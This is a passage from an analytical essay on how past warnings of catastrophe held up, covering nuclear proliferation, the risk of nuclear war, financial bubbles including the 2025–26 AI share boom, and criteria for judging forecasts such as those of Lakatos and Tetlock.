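The warning was "averted" to the extent that treaties and American pressure held countries back, and "mistaken" to the extent that they never wanted the bomb. The evidence for "averted" is strongest for West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. Even if all three had built the bomb and each had prompted one neighbour to follow, there would now be only 15 nuclear powers, the low end of what Kennedy feared for 1975. Most of the error therefore came from the "mistaken" assumption that countries able to build the bomb would do so,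 although the American effort probably did prevent a smaller spread.

Yusuf found no forecast in sixty years that questioned whether nuclear weapons would keep spreading. Even the optimists hoped only to slow the spread. In 1966 American intelligence thought only India was likely to build the bomb in the next several years. In 1975, a year after India's test, the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to build it. Pelopidas argues in *Oracles of Proliferation* (2011) that American experts and officials shared a single view of the nuclear past and future, and that this view limited the policies they could imagine.

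### Forecasts of certain war

In 1960 the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow called it a "certainty" that, unless countries agreed on limits, several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years, by accident or otherwise. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said the world was moving inescapably towards a third world war.

The political scientist John Mueller collected these forecasts in *Atomic Obsession*. Mueller (2009) also quotes a scientist who warned in 1974 that a nuclear explosion would "kill a lot of people" every four or five years. A leading strategist thought in 1960 that the world was "most unlikely" to survive decades of an uncontrolled arms race. This last forecast is hard to fault because it assumed that the race would stay uncontrolled, and the United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their arsenals in 1972.

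Other warnings gave neither a date nor a rate, so no number of peaceful years could contradict them. Humphrey (1982) quotes Lord Mountbatten, a former head of Britain's armed forces, saying that the world stood "on the brink of the final abyss", and the American diplomat George Kennan comparing the arms race to lemmings heading for the sea.

### What eighty years without nuclear war can show

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the chance of nuclear war is h in every year, the chance of n years without one is

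(1 − h)^n

The last column of the table is for someone who in 1945 gave each of the five rates a 20% chance of being right.

| Chance of nuclear war per year | Chance of 80 years without one | Belief in this rate after 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 58% |
| 1% | 45% | 28% |
| 2% | 20% | 13% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 1% |
| 21% (90% per decade) | 1 in 100 million | almost zero |

The record is therefore overwhelming evidence against the view that war was 90% likely in each decade. It is also strong evidence against rates above about 4% a year, which would have given less than a 5% chance of going this long without a war. But it hardly distinguishes between annual rates of 0.1% and 1%.

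Ten years passed without the kind of explosion Snow had called certain, although the test ban of 1963 met part of his condition. The forecast from 1974 was wrong by a wide margin. If deadly explosions came at random and averaged one every five years, the chance of none between 1974 and 2026 would be about 1 in 33,000.

Morgenthau gave no date for the war, so there is no deadline to check his forecast against. But the forecast was "mistaken" because he expected the war to come from the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, which ended peacefully about ten years later.

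A warning that nuclear war has about a 1% chance each year is "open". That risk is still very large, because it makes a war within 80 years more likely than not. The person in the table would have put the chance of war in the first 80 years at 68%, and should now put the chance in the next 80 at 31%. Those figures depend on the invented starting beliefs, but anyone who took the danger seriously in 1945 and has updated on the years without nuclear war should now be less worried, though not close to certain of safety.

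The risk also need not have been the same every year, and a long peace could include one extremely dangerous year. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "between one out of three and even". If the chance was one in three that year and 0.5% in each of the other 79, the chance of getting through all 80 was again about 45%.

### How near the near-misses were

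In the missile crisis, the United States blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped small practice charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled decades later that the exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. In Orlov's account, the captain then calmed down, partly thanks to Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard. Other veterans of the mission have doubted that the captain came so close to firing.

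On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. The system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as launches. Petrov had no power to launch anything, though he is often credited with saving the world. His superiors would also have looked for confirmation from ground radar, which would have shown nothing.

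That November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and Soviet forces put some nuclear-armed aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. An American intelligence review written in 1990 and declassified in 2015 concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". A 1984 intelligence estimate had found that Soviet leaders did not really expect an attack, and some historians who have worked in eastern European archives agree.

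These disputes are mostly about how many more things had to go wrong for war to start. Suppose there was a 50% chance that an officer in Petrov's place would have reported a real attack, a 20% chance that his superiors would then have believed him despite their radar, and a 20% chance that the leadership would then have fired. The chance of war that night would have been 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a frightening incident can have had a small chance of ending in war.

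Even a small chance of war adds up over repeated crises, however. Barry Blechman and Stephen Kaplan of the Brookings Institution counted 19 incidents between 1946 and 1973 that involved America's strategic nuclear forces. If each had carried a 2% chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding it in all 19 would have been 68%. At 20% each, it would have been 1.4%. The absence of nuclear war is therefore good evidence that the typical crisis was less dangerous than people feared at the time, but a few could have been very dangerous.

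### Exaggeration or luck

Mueller thinks the danger was always exaggerated, and in 2026 he made a similar argument about AI. In the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, he writes that early nuclear thinkers overestimated "the delicacy of the balance of terror". In his view, the major powers remembered the Second World War and were fairly content with what they had after it, so they would probably have stayed at peace even without nuclear weapons. He points out that none of the feared disasters, from accidental war to nuclear terrorism, has happened, and says that unless the danger was exaggerated, we must be "the luckiest people in history".

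That choice is too stark, because a 1% annual risk of war would still leave a roughly even chance of avoiding it for 80 years. Mueller is right about the forecasters who were certain of war, but his argument does not work against those who thought it only possible. Jervis, a political scientist who reviewed *Atomic Obsession*, called the fact "that we are still here" the most startling feature of our time.

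Gavin is less sure than Mueller about the cause of the peace. He agrees that a Soviet Union devastated by war and an America that wanted no territory might not have fought even without nuclear weapons. But he writes that declassified documents show that Cold War crises were "far more unstable and dangerous than we had thought", and that the confrontations over Berlin and Cuba would have been unlikely without nuclear weapons. Governments may also have "averted" some of the danger. After the missile crisis, for example, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line so that their leaders could communicate quickly.

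Another objection is that a nuclear war that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it, so anyone looking back would find no such war, however great the danger had been. This makes the record weaker evidence about wars that would kill everyone. But most possible nuclear wars, and certainly a single bomb on a city, would have left plenty of people to record them, and neither has happened since 1945.

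### The outlook in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, though inspections had stopped in 2020. China, which no such treaty has ever covered, has built up its arsenal to around 600 warheads. The world also had no such limits from 1945 to 1972. There was no nuclear war in that period, but it included the crises over Berlin and Cuba, so an average over all 80 years since 1945 may understate the risk of nuclear war in the years ahead.

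The 2026 war with Iran could slow or speed the spread of nuclear weapons. Before Israel and the United States bombed its main nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The 2025 attacks and the larger war that followed damaged Iran's ability to build a bomb, but they probably also gave its leaders a stronger reason to want one. Other governments may conclude that having a bomb deters attack, because nobody has tried to bomb North Korea's nuclear sites since it acquired one.

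Some American allies have also become less sure of American protection. In recent polls, about 70% or more of South Koreans have supported building a bomb, and in March 2025 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, said his country should look at its nuclear options. *Toward a More Proliferated World* (2020), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, credited treaties, American guarantees and sanctions with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, but questioned whether they would keep working. It examined South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey as countries that might build a bomb. The Saudi crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran built one, his country would do the same as soon as possible.

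These are better reasons for concern than the lists of the 1960s, because they are about what governments want as well as what they can do. But only six countries have built the bomb since Kennedy spoke, about one every ten years, and the last was North Korea in 2006. A forecast of one or two more by the 2040s would fit that record, but predicting ten would require evidence that several governments had started work on a bomb. The clearest signs would be new plants for making bomb fuel, the expulsion of inspectors, or notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which a country must give three months in advance.

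## Early warnings of financial bubbles

A financial bubble is a rise in the price of an asset, such as shares or houses, far beyond what the income from it can justify. Buyers pay more because the price has been rising, and their buying pushes it higher until too few new buyers are left and the price collapses. Booms and crashes, unlike nuclear wars, have happened many times, so researchers can check warnings of a crash against dozens of cases.

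### Greenspan's question

In the late 1990s investors paid ever higher prices for internet and technology shares, many of them in companies that had never made a profit. On 5 December 1996 Alan Greenspan, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, asked in a speech "how do we know when irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values", which might then fall for years, as they had in Japan (Federal Reserve Board, 1996). He gave no date and did not say that American shares were too expensive.

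Investors took the question as a warning anyway. The next day the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 0.6%, and the Nasdaq Composite, which has more technology companies, fell by 1%. One trading day later the Nasdaq was at a record high, according to CNN/Money's *Stocks look bullish again* (1996). It kept rising for more than three years.

| | 5 December 1996 | Peak, March 2000 | Low, 9 October 2002 |
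|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | 1,300 | 5,049 | 1,114 |
| S&P 500 | 744 | 1,527 | 777 |

The 1996 levels are calculated from the closing prices and losses in CNN/Money's *Dow ends wild day down 55* (1996), and the 2002 levels come from CNN/Money (2002).

Imagine three investors who each had $1,000 in the index on the day of the speech. The first kept it there, and the second sold and held cash. The third bet on a fall by selling short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later to return to the lender. The next table shows what each would have had, ignoring interest, dividends and fees.

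| | Nasdaq, 2000 peak | Nasdaq, 2002 low | S&P 500, 2000 peak | S&P 500, 2002 low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed in | $3,883 | $857 | $2,052 | $1,043 |
| Sold | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Bet on a fall | −$1,883 | $1,143 | −$52 | $957 |

The investor who bet against the Nasdaq would have profited only if he could have put in more money. His $1,000 was gone by 26 April 1999, when the index closed at more than twice its 1996 level, almost eleven months before its peak. He would have needed another $1,883 to keep the bet open and collect $1,143 in 2002.

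The Nasdaq had to fall 74% from its peak to return to its level on the day of the speech, and it fell 78%. The S&P 500 had to fall 51% but fell 49%, so it stayed slightly above its level that day. The index also contained banks, oil companies and food makers, whose shares had risen less in the boom and mostly held up better afterwards.

With interest from Treasury bills, the seller's $1,000 would have grown to about $1,290 by October 2002, while an S&P 500 investor who collected dividends would have had about $1,130. But that comparison ends on the best possible day for the seller. Elfenbein (2014) calculates in *Irrational Exuberance Turns 18* that a broad index of American shares returned 307% in the 18 years after the speech, despite two crashes. Treasury bills returned roughly 50%.

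According to an article in Project Syndicate, the Yale economist Robert Shiller predicted in 1996 that the S&P 500 would be worth less in January 2006 than ten years earlier, after inflation, and his arguments prompted Greenspan's speech. The index roughly doubled over the decade, while consumer prices rose by less than a third. Company profits also roughly doubled, which made his warning out of date. In March 2009 the index briefly fell below its inflation-adjusted level of January 1996, but only after a collapse in mortgage lending that he had not forecast in 1996.

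### Why a judgment of value gives no date

Suppose a share costs $100 but the company's likely profits justify only $50, and this justified value grows by 7% a year. The price could halve next month, stay at $100 for ten years while the value catches up, or double before it falls. An analyst who is right about the $50 still doesn't know which will happen, because that depends on when other investors change their minds.

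A predicted date for a crash also tends to be wrong once people believe it. If everyone knew that shares would crash on 1 June, they would sell in May, and the crash would come then. R Street's *Alan Greenspan’s ‘irrational exuberance,’ then and now* makes this point, and reports that Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin had advised Greenspan not to talk about share prices because doing so would probably damage his credibility.

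An investor who acts on a correct judgment can therefore go bankrupt before the price falls. Suppose he has $100 and sells short one share at $100, and the price rises to $200 before falling to $60. He would make $40 if he could hold on until the end, but at $200 the share he owes is worth everything he has, including the $100 from the sale. American brokers generally require an investor's own money to equal at least 30% of the value of the shares he has borrowed. Once the price passes about $154, he must add money or the broker will close the bet, leaving him with about $46.

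He could bet less. With a quarter of a share he would survive the rise to $200, but he would make only $10 for being right. He could also buy an option to sell the share at $100, which limits his loss to the cost of the option. But options expire, so he would need to be right about the date as well as the value.

Traders say that being early is the same as being wrong. This is true of an investor who bets against a stock and whose broker closes the bet when the price rises, since he loses as much as someone who misjudged the company. It is less true of someone who sells his shares and waits, because he gives up gains but cannot be ruined if the price keeps rising.

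### Clients who leave

Professional investors have a further problem, because most of the money they bet with belongs to other people. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, studied arbitrage, which means buying something cheap and selling the same or a similar thing where it is dear. In theory arbitrage corrects wrong prices. In their model, a fund manager knows an asset's true value and knows that the price will eventually reach it, but the gap may widen first. The clients know neither fact and see only whether the manager is making money. The fund's size after the first period is

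new size = old size × (ax + 1 − a)

where x is what each dollar in the fund has become, and a measures how strongly clients react to results. If a = 1, clients leave their money alone, and a fund of $100 million that loses 20% shrinks to $80 million. If a = 2, it shrinks to $60 million, because clients withdraw another $20 million.

Clients withdraw their money after losses, just when the bet has become most attractive because the gap between price and value has widened. Shleifer and Vishny do not think this is foolish, since a client who cannot follow the strategy cannot tell a good manager with bad luck from a bad one, and losses are some evidence of a bad one. Managers who foresee these withdrawals make smaller bets from the start, so wrong prices last longer.

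Julian Robertson's hedge fund company, Tiger Management, is the best-known example. Robertson thought technology shares were absurdly expensive and refused to buy them. From August 1998 his clients withdrew $7.7 billion, and on 30 March 2000, 20 days after the Nasdaq peaked, he announced that he was closing the funds. The boom was only part of his trouble, since he had also lost heavily on the Japanese yen and on a large stake in an airline. But he was right about technology shares, and his clients left before prices fell.

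Michael Burry, who ran a smaller fund called Scion Capital, avoided the same end by restricting withdrawals. In 2005 he began buying insurance-like contracts that would pay out if American mortgage bonds defaulted. The contracts required regular premiums, and in 2006 the fund lost money while house prices were only starting to weaken. Many clients wanted to leave, but Burry used the fund's rules to stop them from withdrawing the money tied up in the contracts, and some threatened to sue. In 2007 and 2008 the bet made his clients hundreds of millions of dollars.

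### Traders who wait for each other

Lack of money cannot be the whole explanation, because large investors together often have enough to bring a price down. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) explains why they may not. In its model, a price starts to outgrow the asset's value at a moment nobody observes. Traders then notice one after another, and none knows whether he was among the first or the last to notice. The bubble bursts only when enough traders have sold. A trader who sells too early misses most of the gains, so each one waits.

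A trader can be sure that a share is overpriced, expect it to crash within a year and still have good reason not to sell today. In an invented example, a share gains 3% a month more than a safe investment, and a crash would take 40% off its price. A trader who cares only about average returns should hold it for another month if the chance of a crash in that month is below about 7%. At 7% a month, the chance of a crash within a year is nearly 60%.

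Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed George Soros's $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, bought technology shares although he considered them overvalued. He stayed too long, lost heavily and resigned in April 2000. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said, as quoted by Abreu and Brunnermeier. Robertson had also considered the shares overvalued but chose not to buy them. The closing of his funds and Druckenmiller's resignation both came within weeks of the peak.

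In this model, minor news can cause a large fall by prompting traders to sell at the same time. Crashes are therefore hard to forecast even with good information about companies, because the trigger may have little to do with those companies.

### Fama's objection

Eugene Fama, a Chicago economist who shared the 2013 Nobel prize with Shiller, doubts that bubbles exist in any useful sense. He defines a bubble as an irrational rise that implies a predictable strong decline, and says that nobody has found a reliable way to predict the decline. On this view, a warning that prices are too high is not a forecast unless it indicates when they will fall. People remember the dot-com boom as a bubble because it burst, and they forget booms that did not end in a crash.

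Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested this by starting from the rises instead of the crashes. They identified all 40 cases since 1928 in which an American industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They checked whether the shares fell by 40% or more from any point in the following two years.

| Rise over two years, also net of the market | Share that crashed within two years |
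|---|---|
| Any industry at any time | 14% |
| 50% or more | 20% |
| 100% or more | 53% (21 of 40) |
| 150% or more | 80% (12 of 15) |

Fama was right about average returns. Over the two years after doubling, the 40 industries returned about 0% on average, no worse than the market. Some kept rising. Health companies doubled between 1976 and 1978, then gained more than 65% a year for three years. Even the 21 industries that later crashed kept rising for about half a year first, gaining another 30% on average. An investor who bet against every industry as soon as it doubled would often have lost money before prices fell.

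But he was wrong if he meant that the decline is entirely unpredictable, since a doubling in prices raised the chance of a crash from 14% to 53%. Crashes were more likely when price rises had recently accelerated, prices had become more erratic, young companies had risen most, many companies were issuing new shares, and the whole market was expensive relative to profits. Heavy trading and fast-growing sales did not help distinguish the booms that crashed from those that didn't, and heavy trading was common in both.

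Forty cases is a small sample, and they are not independent, since four of them belong to the dot-com boom. With eleven warning signs tested, one or two could have looked useful by chance. Greenwood and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 107 booms in 31 other countries. Half of those crashed too, and most of the same signs worked.

Greenwood and colleagues chose the two-year limit so that nobody could call a bubble in 1996 and claim to have been right in 2000. Greenspan's warning failed by that standard. But Fama's demand for an end date is too strict, because a forecast such as "an even chance of a 40% fall within two years" can be scored without naming the day of the peak.

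### Forecasters who always warn

The score matters because some forecasters predict a crash every year. If there is a 10% chance of a crash in any given year, someone who predicts one every year for 20 years has an 88% chance of being right at least once. On average, they will be right twice and wrong 18 times. Their warnings contain no information about timing because they give the same one every year. A doubling in two years is a better signal because most industries rarely double that fast.

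The American business forecaster Roger Babson is famous for predicting the 1929 crash that September, weeks before it happened. In the same speech he said he was repeating a warning he had given in 1927 and 1928, so he was right about the timing once in three attempts. People who sold after his first warning still did well, because by 1932 American shares had fallen by almost 90%, far below their 1927 level. The cost of selling early depends on the size of the eventual fall, which forecasters also rarely know.

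### AI shares in 2025 and 2026

The boom in AI shares is a current test of such warnings. In August 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that investors were overexcited about AI. In September Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called share prices "fairly highly valued". Fortune (2025) compared his remark with Greenspan's speech and noted that the market had barely moved. On 8 October the Bank of England warned that the risk of a sharp fall had increased and that shares in AI companies looked especially expensive. The Nasdaq closed above 23,000 for the first time that day. In November a regulatory filing showed that Burry had bought options that would gain if shares in two AI companies, Nvidia and Palantir, fell. He also closed his fund to outside clients that month, so unlike in his earlier bet, he had no clients who could demand their money back.

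None of them gave a date. The Nasdaq peaked at 27,600 on 6 October 2026 and had fallen 12%, to 24,187, by 4 December.

| Warning | Nasdaq at the time | Change to the peak | Change to 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, August 2025 | about 21,600 | +28% | +12% |
| Powell, September 2025 | about 22,600 | +22% | +7% |
| Bank of England, October 2025 | 23,043 | +20% | +5% |
| Burry's filing, November 2025 | about 23,830 | +16% | +1% |

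Anyone who sold because of one of these warnings missed a large gain, most of which has since disappeared. Including interest, someone who moved into Treasury bills on the day of the Bank's warning ended up with about as much money as someone who stayed invested.

Shares closer to AI have done worse than the index. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November 2026 (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). On 4 December Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, fell another 7.8% after a report that it would miss a deadline for filing its accounts (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026). A late filing might be minor news that gets everyone to sell at once, or a sign of real trouble. News the same day about OpenAI's revenue had more to do with value. The revenue was running at about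 $50 billion a year, no higher than two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's own target.

The Bank of England renewed its warning in late November. It still considered share prices "stretched" on some measures, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). It was also worried about debt, because the largest cloud computing companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Greenspan said in 1996 that central bankers need not worry about a collapsing bubble unless it threatens production and jobs. The crash of 2000 mostly hurt shareholders, but the mortgage crash of 2008 did far more damage because banks had lent and borrowed so heavily against houses.

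Whether this is the start of a crash is "open". Falls of 12% are common and often reverse. A 40% fall from the peak would take the Nasdaq to about 16,600. The index rose by only about half in the two years before its 2026 peak, compared with nearly tripling in the two years before March 2000. The smaller rise is a reason to expect a smaller fall, though chipmakers and other AI companies had risen much faster than the index. Under the two-year rule of Greenwood and colleagues, the period for judging the Bank's first warning ends in October 2027.

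The most useful evidence before then will be whether revenue from AI catches up with spending on it. A crash would not show that the technology had failed. The internet kept spreading after the crash of 2000, and Amazon, whose shares fell by more than 90%, later became one of the largest companies in the world.

### When being early is cheap

An investor who acts too early on a warning of a bubble can lose money. A short seller's possible loss has no limit, whereas Matthew Simmons could lose only the $5,000 he had bet on the price of oil. If losses force the short seller to close his position before prices fall, he gains nothing from the fall. An investor who has only sold his shares can change his mind and buy back in at a price he can look up.

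Being early about a physical danger usually costs less than being early about a bubble, and being late can do far more harm. If new drains for the leaking dam cost $10 million and the owner can borrow at 5%, building them ten years before they are needed adds about $6 million in interest. If the owner builds them a year too late, the town is destroyed and people drown, which no later payment can undo.

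This argument supports acting early only where there is good evidence for the mechanism. If the dam is sound, the owner has wasted $10 million, and a government that acts on every warning will soon run out of money for the real ones. Precautions can also do irreversible harm, as India's sterilization campaign did. But if the leak is real, the owner does not have to guess when the dam would fail, because the drains will still be there in year fourteen. The short seller could not wait, because his broker closed his bet at $154.

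## What separates the warnings that held up from those that failed

The eight cases contain more than eight forecasts, so some rows of this table have more than one verdict.

| Case | Mechanism | Stated date | What happened | Reason for the miss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malthus | More people share the same land, so wages fall back | None, since the pressure was permanent | Population and wages both rose after 1800 | Growth came to depend less on land | Overtaken |
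| *The Population Bomb* | Population outgrows food, so hundreds of millions starve | The 1970s | Famines killed a few million, and the world death rate fell | New wheat and rice | Overtaken |
| *The Limits to Growth* | Growth uses up resources and adds pollution until industry and population shrink | About 2072 at the latest; about 2015 in the standard run | Growth has continued | More resources and better extraction than in the standard run | Standard run overtaken so far; main warning open |
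| Peak oil | Oil fields run down, so output peaks and declines | About 1970 for the US; various years from 1983 to 2010 for the world | US output peaked in 1970 but passed its old record in 2018; world output kept rising | Shale and other new sources | Overtaken; the single curve mistaken |
| Y2K | Two-digit years make programs miscalculate | 1 January 2000 | Mostly minor failures | Repairs, and few chips that used the date | Fault averted; end of civilization mistaken; serious disruption open |
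| Climate | Greenhouse gases trap heat | 2013 to 2018 for an ice-free Arctic summer | A third of the summer ice has gone | Forecasters extended a short, fast trend | Late |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Countries able to build the bomb build it | 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s | Seven in 1975, nine now | Most able countries did not want it, and allies and treaties restrained others | Mostly mistaken, partly averted |
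| Nuclear war | Rivalry or accident leads to a nuclear attack | Within ten years of 1960, in one forecast | No nuclear attack since 1945 | Crises were less likely to end in war than forecasters thought, or the world was lucky | Inevitable war mistaken; a risk of about 1% a year open |
| Bubbles | Prices far above value fall when buyers run out | Usually none; investors read Greenspan's 1996 question as a warning of a fall soon | The Nasdaq peaked in 2000, then fell 78% | The date depends on when other investors sell | Late for the Nasdaq; AI shares open |

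In almost every case, the forecaster had found a mechanism that was at least partly real, so showing that a mechanism exists is far from enough to show that the harm will come. Six narrower questions better separate the warnings that held up from those that failed.

### Does the harm grow with the driver?

A warning can be "late" only if the cause of the predicted harm is still present. Carbon dioxide is still building up in the air, so it is reasonable to still expect an ice-free Arctic summer. World population growth has slowed by more than half since Ehrlich wrote, so it is harder to still expect the famines he predicted.

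A warning can also lose credibility when the cause it names grows but the predicted harm does not, since the harm should have grown too if the mechanism worked as described. England's population more than tripled between 1740 and 1860, yet wages rose. The number of countries able to build a nuclear bomb grew about as much as forecasters expected, but few built one.

So it is better to check the driver and the harm together. If the flow from the leaking dam has doubled but surveyors find the top has not sunk, the leak may be less dangerous than the engineer thinks. Climate projections pass this test, because temperatures have risen roughly in line with the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap.

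The check is of little use when the harm comes all at once. Share prices can keep rising until the day a crash begins, and a world heading for nuclear war might look peaceful until the first missile launch.

### Have other predictions from the same mechanism come true?

Most mechanisms imply several predictions, and some can be checked long before the main date. In 1967 the climate modellers Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that extra carbon dioxide would warm the ground but cool the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins about 10 to 15 kilometres up. Measurements have since shown both, although ozone loss caused part of the cooling. A brighter sun would have warmed both, so the cooling is also evidence against the rival explanation that the sun caused the warming. Ehrlich's mechanism implied less food per person and a higher death rate, but food per person rose and the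 death rate fell.

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos turned this idea into a general test in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. Like Duhem, he thought that one failed prediction is not enough to reject a theory, and he added that every theory faces some contrary evidence from the start. He therefore judged the whole series of revised theories. He called a series progressive if each version predicted something new and some of those predictions came true, and degenerating if the revisions only explained away old failures.

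One of Lakatos's main examples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet. The comet is also a good example of how to justify a delay. Before it reappeared, the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut calculated how long the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would delay it, and he was off by only about a month. Lakatos contrasted Newton's theory with Marxism. Marxists had predicted that workers would become poorer and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrial country. Workers instead became richer and the revolution came in Russia, and Marxists explained both afterwards.

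By this standard, Ehrlich's defence of his famine forecast was degenerating. He gave the famines another ten years, and later counted chronic hunger toward the forecast, though hunger of that kind already existed in 1968. The record of peak oil is mixed. The correct forecast of the 1970 American peak was the kind of surprising success Lakatos looked for. When world output kept rising, some defenders said that only conventional oil had peaked. Campbell and Laherrère could fairly say so because they had specified conventional oil in 1998. Anyone who had forecast a peak in all oil was just narrowing the claim, which Lakatos considered an unscientific way to rescue a theory.

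Lakatos's test has two limits here. A degenerating theory can recover, so the result is never final. Lakatos also wrote that scientists should not drop a theory until they have a better one, but that rule suits science more than public policy, because a government can stop planning for a famine without a better theory of famines.

### Had critics named the countervailing force?

In several of the cases where a countervailing force outweighed the predicted harm, critics had already named that force. Economists who criticized *The Limits to Growth* said higher prices would lead people to find substitutes, and Gonzalez and McKelvey expected more oil than Hubbert did. Ehrlich, who warned of famine, himself described the new high-yield wheat.

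But critics of sound warnings also name such forces. In 2001 the atmospheric physicist Richard Lindzen and colleagues proposed that high tropical clouds would shrink as the world warmed, letting more heat escape. Later research found the effect far too weak to prevent much warming. A critic's objection deserves more weight if someone has measured the force and found it large or growing, as with the acreage of new grain that Ehrlich reported.

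The cases also differ in whether people could profit by preventing the harm. In those that ended as "overtaken", people could mostly make money by relieving the shortage. A farmer who plants better wheat has more to sell, and so does a company that drills in shale. Cutting emissions is rarely profitable in the same way, which may be why markets have relieved shortages of food and oil much faster than they have reduced greenhouse gases, at least until solar panels became cheap.

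EUISS concludes that forecasters find it easier to think of new developments than to predict how people will respond to them. Optimists have this difficulty too, since they may expect a response that nobody has a reason to make.

### How many steps lie between the driver and the harm?

In these cases, forecasts that depended on fewer steps have done better. If a disaster requires five things to go wrong in turn, and each has an 80% chance once the one before it has happened, the chance of all five is only 33%. Scientists predicted average temperature well but were much less accurate about summer sea ice in the Arctic. Programmers were right that two-digit years would cause wrong sums, but civilization would have ended only if many other things had then failed too.

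Even a short chain of events does not guarantee an accurate date. An overpriced share is only one step from a fall in price, yet nobody can say when the fall will come. A harm may also have several possible causes. If four independent chains each have a 33% chance of ending in the same disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 80%. A weak link in one chain is therefore a good reason to doubt that chain, but the danger may remain.

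### Did people act, and what would count as a refutation?

The order of events can show whether a warning prevented the harm. The Y2K repairs followed the warnings, but India bought its Mexican seed before Ehrlich's book came out. Warnings about the spread of nuclear weapons fall between these cases, since they prompted only part of the restraint.

A forecaster can state in advance what would refute a warning and still be wrong. Ehrlich's forecast and the early climate projections were both easy to check, and only the climate projections mostly held up. Pachauri's "too late" is so vague that it cannot be tested. If a forecaster will not name any result that would count against the warning, the other five questions are also hard to answer.

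### "Right, but early"

Philip Tetlock studied this excuse and six others in a 2005 book based on almost 20 years of forecasts by 284 experts. Most had doctorates, and they averaged 12 years of experience, according to Collins's summary of the book, *Expert Political judgment*. They gave probabilities for political and economic events, such as whether a country's growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. They did barely better than someone who gave each of the three outcomes an equal chance.

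Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones and change their minds more easily. Foxes were more accurate. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, after serious mistakes hedgehogs relied more on excuses such as bad luck, an outside shock or having been right at the wrong time.

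Tetlock also compared how much experts changed their beliefs with how much they should have changed them under Bayes' rule. After a correct forecast, foxes made 60% of the required change and hedgehogs 80%. After a wrong one, foxes made 59% and hedgehogs only 19%.

Suppose an expert makes one correct forecast and one wrong one, and each should shift their confidence in their theory by 20 percentage points, so that the two cancel out. A typical fox gains 12 points of confidence after the correct forecast and loses 12 after the wrong one. A typical hedgehog gains 16 and loses 4, ending up 12 points more confident than before. A hedgehog can therefore grow surer of a theory for decades while being wrong half the time.

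Tetlock tested the excuse of bad timing by rescoring the forecasts, giving partial credit for those that experts called near misses. This helped hedgehogs more than foxes, because hedgehogs had more misses, but they matched the foxes' accuracy only when the credits were implausibly large. So although some experts may well have been right but early, that cannot explain the hedgehogs' poor record as a whole.

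Tetlock also thinks the defence is weak when experts will not let their rivals use it. A geologist who says that a peak forecast for 2005 was merely early should allow the same excuse to an economist who wrongly expected oil to be cheap in 2008. Experts also tended to remember their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been.

The experts in Tetlock's study mostly forecast ordinary politics and economics rather than disasters, so his percentages may not apply exactly here. He also found that experts who appeared more often in the media were more overconfident. This bears on famous warnings because it suggests that the public hears too many precise dates.

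### How the choice of cases affects the result

A list made up of failed predictions can't show how often predictions fail. Hansen and Tickner's review is a useful check on such lists because most of its 88 cases came from a few writers who argued that people had overreacted. Hansen and Tickner accepted four of the cases as false alarms, requiring at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was absent.

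The best documented of the four is swine flu. In 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at an American army base and killed one. Scientists knew of no new flu strain that had appeared without causing a major epidemic, and outbreaks in 1946, 1957 and 1968 suggested an eleven-year cycle. One adviser proposed making the vaccine and storing it until signs of an epidemic were clearer, but others feared that distribution would then take too long. The government vaccinated 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the programme led to some deaths. Storing the vaccine would have let officials watch the driver, here the number of infections, before exposing anyone to side effects.

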